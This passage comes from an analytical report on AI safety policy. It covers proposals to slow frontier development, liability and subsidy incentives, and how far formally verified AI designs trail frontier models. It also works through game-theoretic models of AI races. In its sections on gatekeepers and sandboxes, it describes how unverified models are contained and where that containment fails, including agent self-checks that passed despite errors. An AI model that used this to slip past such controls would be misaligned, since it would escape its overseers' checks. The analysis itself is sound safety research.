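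Rivals copied this practice within weeks, but it costs far less than delaying a model. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" is even weaker evidence. Axios reported in August that all the frontier companies had signed it, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, supported Amodei's September proposal but doubted that research itself would slow. He thought companies might instead keep new abilities from the public.

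Amodei's proposed law shows how much more a company will accept if its rivals have to accept it too. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic, his company, is trying out a 14-day wait on its own. The proposed wait is four to six times as long, which is a rough measure of how much competition weakens safety measures.

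He also proposes compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, limits on the overall pace of development and a power for regulators to stop unsafe models, but he states no limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

In his September essay, Amodei claims that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. The commercial claim is plausible, since companies that slow down together keep their relative positions, but the claim about the American lead is harder to reconcile with his own figures. He hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities, but he also estimates that the lead over China is usually six to twelve months. If China kept its present speed, a one-year delay would use up the whole lead.

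His answer is to slow China as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his conditions. The United States would restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect its models better against theft, and stop rivals from training models on American models' outputs without permission. So his case for slowing down depends partly on how well those controls work, which an American safety regulator can't guarantee.

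### What the two governments have said

The American and Chinese governments both treated Amodei's call for a slowdown as a way to lose. President Trump rejected it, and Alberto's September 2026 commentary, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also reports that Beijing dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

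Both then took small steps towards cooperation. On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed both steps.

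Neither step requires anyone to delay a model. The accord is voluntary, and governments would use a hotline to tell each other about an accident after it has started. But a hotline could make a later agreement easier, because each government would learn how the other investigates AI failures. Trump's government had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, so it will accept some cost to an American company when the danger seems immediate. It resists general rules that slow the whole industry in advance.

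Companies also need government help for some of the coordination they want. Amodei notes that the forms of cooperation that would do most to control the pace of AI development are legally difficult. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, so two companies that jointly postponed their models could face a lawsuit even if both acted out of caution. Congress could remove that obstacle without requiring a safety guarantee.

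### Paying for guarantees instead of requiring them

Governments can also make verifiable designs cheaper or more profitable without requiring them. This avoids most of the competition objection, because a company that ignores the incentive loses nothing. But the most dangerous systems may then never come with a guarantee.

A tax credit for safety research would refund part of the cost of specifications and verification tools. In the earlier invented example, a 20% credit would cut the cost of the tools from £150 million to £120 million, making verification cheaper than ordinary testing from the sixteenth model instead of the nineteenth. But a company that makes no profit owes no tax on profits, so the credit would be worth little to it unless the government paid it in cash.

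Tax authorities would also have to decide what counts as safety research. Zhao Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese tax cut for companies that spent enough on research, and estimated in 2021 that about 24% of the research spending companies reported was other spending relabeled as research. AI developers could easily do the same, since work that makes a model follow instructions better can serve both safety and sales. A credit limited to published specifications, proof tools and verified components would be harder to abuse, and rivals could use what it paid for.

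Under a procurement preference, public bodies would buy verified systems where they are available, or pay more for them. Governments run or regulate many of the services that suit verification best, such as power and water. They could also promise in advance to buy a product that meets a published standard. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers supplied them. But similar vaccines already existed in rich countries, so the money mainly had to pay for adaptation and factories. A promise to buy verified grid controllers would resemble this more closely than a promise to buy a verified general-purpose assistant, which nobody knows how to design.

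Buyers can also pay for the wrong certificate. From July 2002, American agencies had to buy independently evaluated products to protect national-security systems. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a high-level security certificate that October. The standard behind it assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed" community of users, and most people would not describe the internet that way. A government that prefers verified AI would therefore have to write the world model and specification into the contract.

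Liability could make unverified systems more expensive by charging developers for the harm those systems cause. Suppose a large blackout would cost a grid operator £5 billion in damages. An uncertified controller with a 1% yearly chance of causing one has an expected cost of £50 million a year. The verified controller from the earlier example, with a 0.05% chance, would reduce that to £2.5 million. The saving would pay for £150 million of verification tools in a little over three years.

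A company has less financial incentive to prevent accidents when the damages would exceed what it can pay. The American nuclear industry deals with this by sharing the cost. Each reactor site carries its own insurance, and after a serious accident every reactor owner contributes to a common fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar fund for frontier developers would give them a financial reason to care how carefully their rivals work, which would partly reverse the commercial pressure to cut corners. However, foreign developers might not pay into it, and no fund could compensate for human extinction.

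A shared fund could also weaken developers' incentive to make their systems safe if their contributions did not depend on safety. Charging lower contributions for verified systems would help, as long as the fund's managers could judge what a certificate covered.

Amodei wants to keep ordinary liability alongside new regulation. Companies would pay for harm when they failed to take reasonable care, and complying with an AI law wouldn't protect them. Whether this favours verifiable designs depends on what courts consider reasonable. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time. The judges reasoned that an industry could be too slow to adopt a cheap and available precaution. Once verified grid controllers are on sale at a modest price, a court could find a power company negligent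 for not buying one. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a chatbot developer, because no verified chatbot is available.

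## How far verifiable designs lag frontier systems

OpenAI and Anthropic absorbed delays of a few weeks in 2026. A guarantee requirement would be a far greater burden if verifiable designs trail the best models by years. Whether they do depends on what "verifiable" means. The word can describe a neural network with a proved property, ordinary software that an unverified AI wrote together with a proof, or a verified gatekeeper that checks what an unverified model proposes to do. The gap for neural networks is enormous and shows little sign of narrowing. The gap for software has shrunk very quickly since 2025, and nobody seems to have measured the gap for gatekeepers.

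### Neural networks with proved properties

Researchers have held a yearly competition for tools that verify neural networks since 2020. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit, and must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the networks in the latest round ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters. Language models use the transformer architecture, and the benchmark for transformers contained two image classifiers of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Its designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

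OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their leading models. The last flagship whose size OpenAI disclosed, GPT-3 in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as the largest network in the competition and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers.

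The properties that can be proved are also much narrower than anything a safety law would need. A typical proof shows that a network will still label a given photograph correctly if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. Any other photograph needs a new proof.

Some benchmarks come closer to the grid example. In one, the tools check whether a network that predicts how to run a power system could break the system's limits by more than a set tolerance while demand varies within a range. The nearest thing to a guarantee about language involves filters with about 4,000 parameters, one of which detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate, unverified model first converts each sentence into numbers, which the benchmark treats as a point in a 30-dimensional space. The tools then try to prove that the filter answers correctly everywhere inside a box around known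 phrasings. A proof would not cover new phrasings that fall outside the box.

Larger neural networks are harder to verify because the number of cases a tool may have to check can double with each added neuron. A tool starts with the range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron could output. The most common kind of neuron passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose an input lies between −1 and 1, one neuron receives it, another receives its negative, and the network adds their outputs. The total can't exceed 1, because at least one of the neurons always outputs zero. But each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so a tool that tracks them separately calculates an upper limit of 2. To prove that the limit is 1, the tool can split the problem into positive and negative inputs. If thirty neurons could each receive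 either a positive or a negative number, the tool may need to check 2³⁰ cases, which is more than a billion. Good tools use tighter estimates to avoid most of this splitting, but they can't always avoid it.

The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. That rate doesn't measure how close the tools are to handling frontier models, because researchers choose the problems partly to suit existing tools. A tool's answer also isn't yet a certificate. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner, and they describe proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

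Networks trained to be verifiable also perform worse. One of the best certifiable image classifiers correctly labels 83.5% of a standard set of small pictures, while ordinary classifiers exceed 99%. For only 66.0% of the pictures could a tool certify that tiny changes would not alter the certifiable classifier's answer. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2025 that removing most of a language model's connections, which makes its workings easier to analyse, raised the computing needed for a given level of ability by roughly 100 to 1,000 times.

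### Software that comes with a proof

A model whose weights nobody can analyse can still write a program and a proof about it, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed. The seL4 kernel is the usual benchmark for how much work such proofs take. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the original proof at about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. Ammann gives 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, which includes about 600 lines of assembly code and apparently more of the surrounding work.

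AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, changed these numbers in 2026. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, an operating-system kernel that universities use for teaching. The work took the two of them 102 days, or at most 204 person-days, which is slightly less than one working year. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions plus the cost of virtual machines. In *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026), agents guided by one researcher took four weeks to write and verify a small engine for running JavaScript, the language of web pages.

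| Project | Code | Proof | Human time | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years | The C code does what an abstract description of the kernel requires |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | About 1.6 million lines | 102 days | The kernel keeps its internal rules, and certain commands can print only permitted output |
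| SafeJIT, 2026 | About 6,500 lines of C | About 485,000 lines | Four weeks | The engine never crashes, whatever program it runs |

The three proofs establish different things, so the figures somewhat overstate the agents' performance. The xv6 theorem doesn't show that every program keeps making progress, or that one program can't read another's data. SafeJIT could give a wrong answer without violating its theorem. As of November 2026, Ebner had not published the code or proofs, so outsiders couldn't rerun the check. However, both new proofs cover the machine code that the processor executes, while the original seL4 proof stopped at the C code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers security software that agents wrote in a different language, separately estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance has fallen by a factor of 20 to 40.

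Agents also reduce the work of keeping a proof up to date. Any change to xv6's source code can rearrange the whole compiled program, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human experts would want to repair the proofs each time. An agent repaired them within several hours. This partly answers the worry that developers would have to put the same effort into a guarantee again with every release, at least where the guarantee covers software.

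Controlled tests suggest a similar change. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that share memory. The researchers deleted the proofs and had the model prove each lemma again without internet access. When an attempt failed, a proof checker returned the error, and the model could retry up to 30 times. It proved all the lemmas, 79% of them on the first attempt, in about 380 hours of model time. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in benchmarks that were mostly easier.

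The model may have seen some of the original proofs in training. But Kan and colleagues found that its proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases, and it also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in the language it had to use. Much smaller models can do some of this work too. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough for a company to run on its own computers, that proved 52% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project.

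Older results can therefore mislead. The success rates that Ammann quoted, from 27% to 82% depending on the proof language, come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. The paper also reports that models improved from 68% to 96% in about a year on the narrower task of verifying an existing program in the easiest of the three languages.

These programs are still tiny. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines, some 6,000 times as many as xv6. Frontier models are larger than the largest network in the verification competition by about the same ratio. The difference is that the effort needed to prove things about software is falling fast.

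### Whether specifications are now the bottleneck

In most of these successes, people had already stated clearly what the AI should prove. Experts wrote the Iris lemmas over more than a decade and had already split the hard theorems into manageable steps. Kaashoek and Zeldovich were heavily involved in designing the xv6 specifications, and their instructions to the agents totaled about three times the length of their paper.

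Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without that help in *SWE-Proof*. For each of 500 real bug reports from widely used software, they built a formal specification, a correct fix and a proof. One report concerned a chart whose edges the software cut off. The specification requires a box that contains every point in the chart and has a point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, a box far larger than the chart would also satisfy the specification.

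They then gave the reports to Claude Opus 4.8. It fixed 85.0% of the bugs unaided and 95.1% when given a correct specification. When it had to write its own specification, it did no better than unaided. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other AI models, and another breakdown in the same paper implies a figure below 50%. The faulty specifications usually covered only part of the required behaviour, as in the chart example. Testing wasn't a good substitute, since about a quarter of the fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong.

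*Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a set of 581 specification-writing tasks drawn from programming contests, starts from the same premise that specifications become the bottleneck as agents get better at code and proofs. *Specula* (2026) is more optimistic and describes a system in which agents reliably specify existing system code without human help. Its task is easier in one important respect, because people can check a description of existing code against the code, whereas nobody can similarly check a specification against what a legislature meant by "safe".

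Agents can also make a bad specification harder to notice. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether the work was finished. It replied that the theorem about surviving a power cut was empty, because it assumed that the computer always started with a new disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read that far. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents building programs to check other programs' answers. In each of the failures it lists, the agent's own checks had passed, and independent review or testing found the mistake.

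Making proofs easier therefore reduces the total effort only up to a point. If specifications took a tenth of the effort in a past verification project and proofs took the rest, eliminating the proof work would cut the total tenfold, and any further reduction would require a faster way to write specifications. That saving is worthwhile for a kernel, but it helps much less with a chatbot because, as Ammann accepts, nobody knows how to write the specification.

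### Gatekeepers around unverified models

A gatekeeper is software, so cheaper proofs make it cheaper to build. It checks each proposed action and does not depend on the model's weights, so an operator can replace the model with a better one and keep the same proof, which a verified network does not allow. Within the gatekeeper's domain, the system need not lag the frontier.

A system with a gatekeeper loses value when the gatekeeper blocks good actions. If it wrongly rejects 5% of a grid controller's good schedules, and the backup schedule is 90% as valuable, the system loses 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5% of its value. If it wrongly rejects half of what a research assistant tries to do, and the only backup is to do nothing, the loss is 50%. Checking also takes time, which matters more for a controller that must respond in milliseconds than for one that plans an hour ahead.

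Nobody seems to have published figures on how much performance a capable model loses behind a verified gatekeeper in a real system. ARIA cancelled the strand of its programme that would have compared certified controllers with uncertified ones. Its leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the links between power stations, water systems and air traffic control, many of which have moved from dedicated wires to the internet. The firewall would be a useful gatekeeper, but the demonstration wouldn't measure that performance loss.

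In the xv6 kernel, a user can contain an unverified program by running it in a sandbox, which limits what the program can touch. The proof implies that the program can't corrupt the kernel, and that it can't change any file unless it inherited access to that file when it started. But the program can still print anything on the screen. This would hardly matter for a grid controller, but the text on the screen is the main danger from a chatbot.

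### What a lag costs in capability

If a verifiable design trails the frontier by some number of months, the lag can be expressed as a shorter task horizon. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, defines a model's horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If frontier horizons double every D months and a verifiable design follows the same curve L months later, the design's horizon is 2^(−L/D) times the frontier model's.

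If the task horizon doubles every four months, a design 12 months behind is three doublings behind, so it handles tasks one eighth as long. The table below applies this to a frontier model with a 16-hour horizon, about two working days, and also shows a slower doubling time.

| Lag | Share of the frontier horizon, doubling every 4 months | Horizon, doubling every 4 months | Horizon, doubling every 7 months |
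|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1/2 | 8 hours | About 11 hours |
| 12 months | 1/8 | 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| 24 months | 1/64 | 15 minutes | About 1.5 hours |

A four-month lag looks bearable, since a company could still sell a very useful product with half the time horizon. With a 24-month lag, the verifiable design could handle only 15-minute tasks, while its competitor could do two days' work. The gap also depends heavily on the doubling time. If progress slowed to a doubling every seven months, a two-year lag would make the horizon about 11 times shorter instead of 64.

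The calculation assumes that a verifiable design exists that does the same kind of work as the frontier model, only later. No such design exists for general-purpose assistants, so a lag in months has no meaning for them. The calculation also assumes that the frontier curve keeps its shape and that a 50% success rate is the right standard. People who want a guarantee usually want far more reliability than that, so a fair test would hold both systems to the same high success rate.

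Task length isn't the same as economic value either. If an operator can split a two-day job into eight two-hour pieces, the weaker system could deliver much more than an eighth of the value. It might deliver almost nothing on a job that one system has to keep track of throughout.

### Whether frontier progress closes the gap

Better frontier models write better proofs but also raise the standard that verifiable designs have to match, so whether the lag grows or shrinks depends on how fast each improves. Suppose that both start level, and that the length of task they can handle doubles every four months for frontier systems and every six months for verifiable designs. The lag then grows by four months each year, and after three years the verifiable design is 12 months behind and handles tasks one eighth as long. If the verifiable design instead starts 12 months behind but its task length doubles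 every three months, it catches up in three years.

A constant lag can also feel like a widening one. A design that stays 12 months behind always handles tasks one eighth as long, but the gap in task length grows from 14 hours (16 versus two) to 112 hours (128 versus 16) a year later.

For software, frontier progress is closing the gap because the same models write both the programs and the proofs. ARIA expects this progress to reinforce itself. AI companies want hard new tasks to train their models on, and a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests because the model has to show that its program works in every case. ARIA plans to release its tools openly so that frontier developers can train on them. Their models might then improve at proofs faster than at other tasks.

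The remaining disadvantage of verified systems is mostly a safety tax, the extra money and computing that proofs require. The SafeJIT proof is about 75 times as long as the program, and the xv6 proof about 240 times. A company with a fixed budget can therefore still produce far more unverified code than verified code, even if the same model writes both and the lag in months is close to zero. This tax will fall as computing gets cheaper, but cheaper computing will also help rivals who skip the proofs.

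Frontier progress helps less with verifying neural networks, though it does help people build the tools. A small team used Claude Code to write the program that came second in the 2026 competition. It took them two months, and the program settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner. But the largest network in the competition, at 138 million parameters, has been included since 2022. The number of cases can still double with every undecided neuron, however good the programming is. Unless researchers find a way around this, or learn to extract compact programs from networks as Tegmark hopes, verification of whole networks will probably fall further behind.

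With gatekeepers, the operator benefits automatically from each improvement in the model, but only in domains where somebody has written a specification and a world model. It is unclear whether AI will help experts extend these to new domains faster than people find new uses for unverified models, and the results so far on specification writing give little reason to assume that it will.

### What a regulator could measure each year

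To tell whether the gap was growing or shrinking, a regulator would need a separate figure for each of the three kinds of design, because an average would hide important differences between them. It could publish these figures.

| Subject | What to measure each year | Sign that the gap is closing |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | The largest network with an independently checked proof of a fixed property, and the accuracy it gives up | The size grows faster than frontier models do |
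| Verified software | What agents spend to finish a task with a proof, divided by what they spend without one | The ratio falls |
| Specifications | The share of agent-written specifications that pass an independent audit | The share rises |
| Gatekeepers | How well the same model performs with and without the gatekeeper, and how many tasks no specification covers | Both the loss and the number of uncovered tasks fall |
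| General-purpose systems | The task horizons of the best verifiable design and the best unverified one, at the same success rate | The lag in months shrinks |

Existing competitions can't yet supply these figures. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and the 2026 round had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks changed, a higher score could mean better tools or easier problems. One idea that Ladner and colleagues list for future rounds is scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. Software has a similar problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes benchmarks for verified code as few, with no single standard, and many of them as small or tied to one tool. A modest grant could fix much of this.

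The regulator would also have to keep some of the tasks secret, since models may have memorised published ones. It would need the power to make frontier developers disclose the size of their models, at least in confidence. Independent laboratories should run the comparison, because a frontier company that opposes a guarantee requirement has an incentive to put little effort into its verified version, and a company that sells verification tools has an incentive to choose tasks that suit those tools. The regulator could reduce both problems by paying a prize for the best verified system and testing it against whatever unverified model is on sale.

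Yearly updates may still be too infrequent. If horizons double every four months, the frontier horizon grows eightfold between annual reports. A regulator could instead repeat the general-purpose comparison whenever a developer releases a new flagship model. It could keep the proofs about power grids and aircraft controllers on a yearly schedule, because the definitions of a blackout and a collision change much more slowly.

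## When rivals would accept slower, guaranteed AI

General-purpose AI with safety guarantees may trail the frontier for years, if anyone can build it at all. A country that requires guarantees in the meantime has to consider whether its rivals will do the same. They might, depending on what they expect to gain from racing, how much they fear a catastrophe and whether they trust the other side. Game theorists study such choices by giving each outcome a value for each player and working out which combinations of choices would last.

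A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose two rivals can each either show restraint, by using only guaranteed systems, or race with unverified ones. In a deadlock, both prefer a joint race to joint restraint, so neither wants a deal to show restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, both prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a joint race is the only equilibrium. In a stag hunt, both prefer joint restraint and each does best by copying the other, so joint restraint and a joint race are both equilibria.

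Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. If building them costs 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and both end up 1 worse off than if neither had. The post argues that once each country can destroy the other, deciding whether to use the weapons is a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, similarly matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Rivals deciding whether to accept guaranteed AI face both problems at once.

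### ARIA's two rivals

An appendix to the original version of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (ARIA, 2024) models when two rivals would accept slower, guaranteed AI. Winning with an unverified system is worth 1 if no accident follows, losing to a rival's unverified system is worth 0.1, and an accident is worth 0 to both sides. An unverified system causes an accident with probability 50%, and a guaranteed one with probability 0.6%. Rivals who make the same choice are equally likely to win, but one that chooses a guaranteed system while the other chooses an unverified one wins only 5% of the time.

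The value of guaranteed systems depends on how many years of research it takes before people can safely use AI without limits (T), and on the share of unconstrained AI's value that guaranteed systems deliver until then (α₀). The model combines the two into a single figure for the value kept overall:

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533

Here γ discounts each future year by 5.33%, the main American short-term interest rate at the time. Suppose the research takes ten years and guaranteed systems deliver 16.9% of the value in the meantime. At that discount rate, the first ten years make up 40.5% of the total value of the future, and later years make up 59.5%. So α is 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405, or about 0.66. One rival's expected payoffs are then as follows.

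| | The other shows restraint | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| This rival shows restraint | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| This rival races | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both race, each has a 50% chance of avoiding an accident and then an even chance of getting 1 or 0.1, for an expected payoff of about 0.28. A lone racer wins 95% of the time and avoids an accident in half of those cases, which gives 0.475, plus about 0.03 from the 5% chance that its cautious rival wins. If both show restraint, each gets nearly all of the 0.66, because in the model the winner shares the benefits of guaranteed AI almost equally.

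This example is a stag hunt, since 0.66 is more than 0.51 but 0.08 is less than 0.28. Under these formulas, the game is a stag hunt when α is above about 0.505, a deadlock when it is below about 0.278, and a prisoner's dilemma in between. Racing is an equilibrium at every α, because a rival that held back alone would get only about 0.1 even if guaranteed systems kept all their value.

The table below uses the appendix's formula to check Dalrymple's conditions for cooperation, which are under 15 years of research and over 5% of the value. It tests the point at exactly 15 years and 5%, along with three points that he plotted on a chart.

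| Case | Years of research | Value kept meanwhile | Value kept overall (α) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception when the programme began | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 20% | 0.68 | Stag hunt |
| Exactly 15 years and 5% | 15 | 5% | 0.49 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The three plotted points agree with the model, but the stated conditions are slightly too generous. If guaranteed systems deliver 5% of the value, the research can take at most about 14 years. If it takes 15 years, they have to deliver nearly 9%.

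However, the text description of the chart in the revised thesis doesn't match the points. According to Dalrymple, the stag hunt covers cases with 14 years or less of research and more than 50% of the value kept. Yet the same description places both "successful programme" points in the stag hunt, at only 6% and 20%. The description probably lists roughly where each boundary meets the edges of the chart, but in the model the boundaries are curves. If research takes less than about 13 years, rivals face a stag hunt even if guaranteed systems deliver nothing in the meantime. At 20 years, the systems need to deliver about 23% of the value for a stag hunt, at 30 years about 37%, and if the research never ends, about 50%. The third point is at 20% in the description and 16.9% in the appendix, but the game is the same either way.

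### What the cooperative result depends on

The model's most important input is probably the 50% chance of an accident. The appendix calls this the "minimally confident" choice, so it reflects ignorance rather than evidence. At 50%, rivals who expect ten years of research face a stag hunt even if guaranteed systems are worthless until that research ends. If a rival puts the risk at 10%, guaranteed systems must deliver about 78% of unconstrained AI's value over those ten years for the rival to prefer restraint to racing alone.

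The assumption about sharing matters nearly as much. In the model, a rival that loses a race between guaranteed systems still gets 99% of the winner's payoff, because Dalrymple envisaged these systems as a multilateral project. If the loser instead got only a tenth, as it does with unverified systems, rivals would need an α of about 0.88 to face a stag hunt, and both "successful programme" points would become prisoner's dilemmas. A treaty that required guarantees but let the winner keep the profits could therefore fail even if the technology worked as hoped.

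The game also changes if rivals are more patient. At a discount rate of 1%, which the appendix uses elsewhere for the distant future, even the pessimistic point with 30 years of research and 3% of the value is a stag hunt, with an α of about 0.75. Governments with elections every few years probably don't plan that patiently.

Finally, a stag hunt doesn't guarantee cooperation. With the payoffs in the first table, a rival should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than about 57% likely to do the same. At the point with 13 years of research, that threshold is about 87%. Ammann has since judged timely international consensus on verified gatekeepers less likely, and the model shows why better technology might not be enough to produce it.

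### A smaller game, worked by hand

A simpler game makes it easier to see how much each belief matters. The following is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

Two rivals compete for a prize worth 1. If at least one races, there is a probability q of a catastrophe in which each loses D. If no catastrophe follows, two racers split the prize, while a lone racer takes all of it. If both show restraint, no catastrophe happens, but guaranteed systems yield only a share v of the prize, which they split.

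- Both show restraint: each gets v/2.
- Both race: each gets (1 − q)/2 − qD.
- One races alone: it gets (1 − q) − qD, and the other gets −qD.

Joint restraint beats joint racing when v/2 > (1 − q)/2 − qD, which means D > (1 − q − v)/(2q). Joint restraint is stable, meaning neither rival gains by breaking away, when v/2 > (1 − q) − qD, which means D > (1 − q − v/2)/q. The game is a deadlock when D is below the first threshold, a prisoner's dilemma when D is between the two, and a stag hunt when D is above the second.

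| Probability of catastrophe (q) | Share of the prize kept (v) | Restraint is better for both if D exceeds | Restraint is stable if D exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 30% | 0.2 | about 0.8 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.2 | about 40 | 89 |

A threshold of 8 means that a rival must consider the catastrophe at least eight times as bad as the whole prize is good. Tripling the competitiveness of guaranteed systems, from 0.2 to 0.6, lowers the stability threshold from 8 to 6, while tripling the probability of catastrophe, from 10% to 30%, lowers it from 8 to 2. If guaranteed systems gave up no capability (v = 1), the threshold at a 10% risk would still be 4, because a rival that raced alone would take the other's half of the prize as well. Raising the estimated risk from 10% to 18% also lowers the threshold to 4, the same effect as closing the capability gap completely.

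In this range, beliefs about risk matter more than competitiveness, partly because q divides the whole expression, while v only reduces the numerator, and at half weight. Competitiveness matters more for whether rivals want an agreement at all, since at v = 1 they do better if both hold back than if both race, however mild the catastrophe.

Rivals also have to agree about the risk. Suppose both think D is 5, but one government puts the risk at 30% and the other at 10%. The worried government would keep to an agreement as long as the other did. The relaxed one would break it, since 5 is less than 8. The worried government should expect this, so it would race as well. If the obstacle is a difference like this, joint research that narrowed it could do more for cooperation than a better grid controller.

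The game simplifies by assuming that two racers create no more danger than one, that guaranteed systems carry no risk, and that a lone racer takes the whole prize. If the loser instead kept a quarter of the prize, the first row's stability threshold would fall from 8 to about 5.8, a slightly larger drop than tripling v produces.

### Published models of the race

Researchers have studied AI races with more flexible models for over a decade. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is no disaster, the outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

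Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, and that all n teams choose the same safety level s. Each then wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se more to it than a rival's win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises when skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

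The result changes if every team knows everyone's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up could win by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, but if it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worth the risk if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. It can take every precaution if its lead is large, but not if the race is close. For μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster.

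| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capabilities | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information about rivals made the race more dangerous, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. They recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Their model has nothing like a guarantee requirement, but it fits the earlier conclusion that a country with a large lead could more easily bear such a requirement alone.

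*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of computing affects safety. In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms all of them. The odds that a developer avoids a disaster rise with the computing power it uses for safety and fall as its system becomes more powerful. The strength of this second effect, θ, measures the safety tax.

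They solved the model numerically and found that when developers are identical, more expensive computing makes the race safer if and only if θ > a/b, where a measures how well safety improves with more computing and b does the same for performance. If every developer doubles its computing for both purposes, the odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(a − θb). With a and b both at 0.5, that factor is 0.84 when θ is 1.5, so everyone is less safe, and 1.19 when θ is 0.5, so everyone is safer.

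Guaranteed general-purpose systems would probably have a high θ, because specifications get harder to write as systems become more general. If so, cheaper computing would make a race more dangerous even if every developer spent more on safety. In the model, subsidising a careful company can also reduce safety if the subsidy is small or the company is only somewhat more careful than its rivals. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. This is another reason to subsidise specifications and proof tools rather than computing, which a company can also use to improve performance.

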